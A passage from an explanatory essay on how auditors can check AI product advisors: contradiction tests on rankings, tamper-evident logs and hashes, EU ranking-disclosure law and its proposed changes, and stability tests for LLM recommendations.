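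To see how hard the search is in practice, they trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers and treated four features as hidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and whether the customer was a foreigner. They then gave customers the hidden features of other real customers and counted how often the predicted credit risk changed. Swapping all four changed 4.25% of predictions on average, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They report that a user would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of detecting a network that uses hidden features. These counts are rough, since the 4.25% average alone implies about 107 pairs rather than 160. An organisation could manage this many tests, but a single customer realistically could not. The operator can also make testing harder by limiting the number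 of requests or spotting artificial profiles.

Le Merrer and Trédan note that their simple test doesn't apply to recommenders, because recommending one item doesn't rule out recommending another. A ranked list with a stated formula is easier to contradict, because ranking A above B rules out ranking B above A, and each such ordering limits what the formula's weights can be.

Suppose a shop says it uses the same weights for everyone. Two shoppers each have £1,000 to spend and want 1 TB of storage, and the laptops they see differ only in price and storage.

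- The first shopper sees the £1,291 laptop with 1 TB above the £887 one with 512 GB. This requires w_storage × 0.488 > w_price × 0.291, so storage must weigh at least 0.60 times as much as price.
- The second shopper sees a £1,000 laptop with 512 GB above a £1,200 one with 1 TB. This requires w_storage × 0.488 < w_price × 0.200, so storage must weigh less than 0.41 times as much as price.

Each list looks reasonable alone, and the shop could print a table of scores to go with either, but no fixed set of weights produces both. Shoppers could find such contradictions by pooling their lists, without help from the shop.

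Schott and colleagues plan to add personal weights to Cleo, which would weaken this test because a dishonest shop could attribute any contradiction to a difference in taste. Storing the weights in the requirements record and showing them to the shopper before the ranking would prevent the shop from choosing them afterwards.

### Logs, replay and cryptographic proof

For stronger guarantees, Le Merrer and Trédan suggest future research on cryptographic protocols and on systems in which many users share their observations. A product advisor could introduce the protection in stages.

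The most basic requirement is a log. For each list of recommendations, the operator stores the user's message, the language model's raw output, the cleaned record, the versions of the catalogue and the formula, and the list itself. An auditor can then rerun the ranking. The log has to include the raw output because a language model may produce different output from the same message, so rerunning the extraction step wouldn't reliably reproduce the record.

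An operator could still rewrite the log before the audit. A cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file, makes this detectable because changing even one digit in the file produces a different hash. If the advisor gives each shopper the hash of her log entry along with her list, an entry altered later won't match it. Somebody has to keep the hashes, and an independent body would be more reliable than shoppers.

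A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator prove that it produced the list by applying a particular formula to a particular record and catalogue, without revealing confidential parts such as supplier terms. This seems excessive for a sum of four losses, since giving the auditor the code is simpler. It makes more sense if the operator refuses to share the formula with anyone.

Even a perfect proof would show only that a shop calculated its ranking correctly, not that the formula serves the buyer. For example, a shop could prove that it followed its formula for ranking laptops even if it had designed that formula to sell the expensive ones.

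### What EU law requires

European Union law already obliges many online services to explain how they rank products. Four provisions matter most here.

| Provision | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6a | Online marketplaces, where consumers buy from other traders or from each other | The main parameters that determine the ranking of search results and their relative importance, in a section within easy reach of the offers |
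| Regulation 2019/1150, Article 5 | Platforms that connect businesses with consumers, and search engines | The main parameters and their relative importance, including any way for businesses to pay for a higher rank |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms that use recommender systems, except micro and small firms | The main parameters, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for users to change them |
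| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | An independent audit every year, at the company's expense |

These laws require only general statements, such as "we rank mainly by relevance, then by price and customer rating", not a score for each item. Article 5 of Regulation 2019/1150 expressly exempts companies from disclosing their algorithms. Cleo's loss table goes well beyond what the law requires. A marketplace that used Cleo would still have to explain the tie rule and the relative importance of the attributes if these were among the main parameters.

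Only Article 37 gives auditors access to all relevant data and premises, which would be enough for all five checks. Their task, though, is to assess whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including Article 27. They may need to examine the ranking to decide whether the published description is true, but they don't have to establish whether "casual gaming" should mean 16 GB.

A retailer that sells only its own stock will usually fall outside all four provisions, because it isn't an intermediary between buyers and other sellers. A laptop shop with its own advisor could therefore owe its customers no explanation of the ranking. The general EU ban on misleading commercial practices would still apply, and an invented loss table could well breach it. The same legislation bans search results that hide paid placement. How these rules apply to a general chatbot depends on what it does,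 such as whether it lets users buy from other traders.

All four provisions were in force in early December 2026, but the one in Regulation 2019/1150 may be repealed. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to ProMarket, the Commission argues that the Digital Services Act has made large parts of the regulation redundant.

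Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands disagree. Their March 2026 *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* points out that the proposal would keep only a few articles, and those only until the end of 2032. Articles 5 and 7 are not among them. Article 7 requires platforms to disclose when they treat their own products differently from those of other sellers, which is the disclosure most relevant to a slanted advisor. The four governments accept that some overlap needs clearing up, but argue that the newer laws have different purposes and would move enforcement away from national authorities.

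Other governments have moved some way towards them. *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, describes a June compromise that would keep "relevant provisions" of the regulation. The Council announced its agreed position in *Digital rulebook* on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) explains that negotiations between the institutions have to wait for the European Parliament's own position, which it expects to reach in February. Article 5 continues to apply unless a final law changes it.

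A second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, followed on 11 November 2026. According to *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (EUbusiness, 2026), it would give consumers clear rights when an AI agent buys for them and ban false claims that a product has almost sold out. The changes EUbusiness lists for the Consumer Rights Directive concern matters such as repeat in-app purchases and cancelling subscriptions, not ranking. A companion proposal would let the Commission itself investigate large consumer cases and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. That could matter more for product advisors than another disclosure duty, since a general statement about ranking is of little use if nobody has the power to check it.

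### What company disclosures let an auditor check

OpenAI's public description of shopping in ChatGPT lists inputs but not their weights, which is about the level of detail these laws require.

With that description, an outside auditor can check product facts and run experiments. For instance, she can add a budget to half of her requests and see whether cheaper products rank higher, as the description implies. If they don't, the description is wrong or incomplete. Even if the description passes this test, she can't use it to recompute any individual list of recommendations.

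The effect of payment on rank is harder to check from outside. A company can say that sellers can't buy a higher rank whether or not that's true, and it can admit that they can without saying how much a payment raises the rank. An auditor would need the company's contracts and billing records to compare products' ranks before and after their sellers began to pay, alongside similar products whose sellers didn't. This comparison could still mislead if sellers tend to cut their prices when they start paying, so access to the ranking code would be better.

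### Whether auditors do better with more disclosure

Auditors would probably find more faults with a loss table and a log than without them, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect. An auditor who recomputes a deterministic ranking will find any departure from the formula, and no experiment is needed to show this. It is less certain that the table and log help auditors judge whether a requirement or a weight is reasonable, because that depends on human judgment.

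In the apartment experiments described earlier, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its mistakes on an unusual apartment, which gives some reason for caution. Those participants were members of the public making quick estimates. A trained auditor with a checklist might do better, but could still spend her time checking that the columns add up and overlook a missing brand.

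Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands report that some of their authorities have received a notable number of complaints about ranking and about platforms favouring their own products. These complaints suggest that businesses use the existing disclosure rules, but they don't show how many complaints were justified or whether the published parameters helped anyone prove them.

Researchers could run a fairly simple test to find out which kind of access is worth demanding. They would build a laptop advisor with ten planted faults, such as a dropped brand, an inflated memory requirement and a false table. One group of auditors would get only the chat, a second would also get the loss tables, and a third would get the logs, code and catalogue. The researchers would then compare how many faults each group found in a day and how many false accusations it made.

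### Judging a recommendation without a right answer

An auditor who finds the record, the facts and the formula all in order may still not know whether the shopper should follow the advice, because many purchases have no correct answer to compare it with.

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes testing how far a recommendation holds up when the question changes. Vardi and Sedoc define "epistemic warrant" as the range of situations in which there is support for relying on the recommendation. They estimate this range with a "reliance certificate" based on four kinds of test. The table shows these tests applied to one of their questions, whether a laptop or a tablet is preferable for college students.

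| Test | Example | Category if the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | The same words again | No warrant |
| Reword it without changing its meaning | Name the tablet first | No warrant |
| Narrow it | Engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift it | High-school students | Basic warrant |

The first test that the recommendation fails determines its category. If it passes all four, it has strong warrant.

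A recommendation can reasonably change when the user gives more detail. If the model recommends a laptop for students in general but a tablet for art students, the laptop may still be a sensible first answer. A shopping assistant could use this difference to decide what to ask, in this case which subject the student is taking.

Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 choices between two options. The most stable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed the repetition or rewording test on 25 choices, while Llama 3.1 8B failed on 81. A model's stated confidence was a poor substitute for testing. Two models reported 100% confidence about whether a musician should sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their answers when asked again.

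Because no right answers were available, the researchers compared the categories with how much people agreed on the same questions, each answered by about 21 people. Stronger warrant was associated with greater agreement for all seven models, and the correlation was significant for six, ranging from 0.37 to 0.59. The rewording tests contributed to this association for most models, but the broadest tests added nothing significant for any of them. Agreement among people is also an imperfect measure. For example, people split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, yet both Claude models received strong warrant on that question.

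In a second comparison, experts designed or reviewed 40 questions meant to fall into particular categories. The certificates matched the intended category in 30% of cases for the weakest model and 60% for the best. This is some evidence that the method measures what it should, but a shopper would be unwise to rely on a single certificate.

The main weakness of stability tests for auditing a shop is that they don't measure fairness. An assistant that always recommends the operator's own brand would pass every stability test and earn strong warrant each time. Vardi and Sedoc recognise the problem of a "stubborn" model and recommend checking for models that give uniformly high results across very different decisions. An auditor could include pairs in which the operator's product is clearly worse, and fail any assistant that still prefers it, however consistent it is.

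The method also handles only two options at a time. A list of nine laptops contains 36 pairs, and each pair took about 30 requests in the main version of the test, so certifying one list would take nearly 1,100 requests.

Cleo's ranked list needs much less testing of this kind, because its results can vary only at the step where the language model writes the record. An auditor could send three wordings of the casual gaming request 20 times each and compare the 60 records. If the memory requirement varied between 16 GB and 32 GB, she would know that the top-ranked laptop depended on the shopper's wording.
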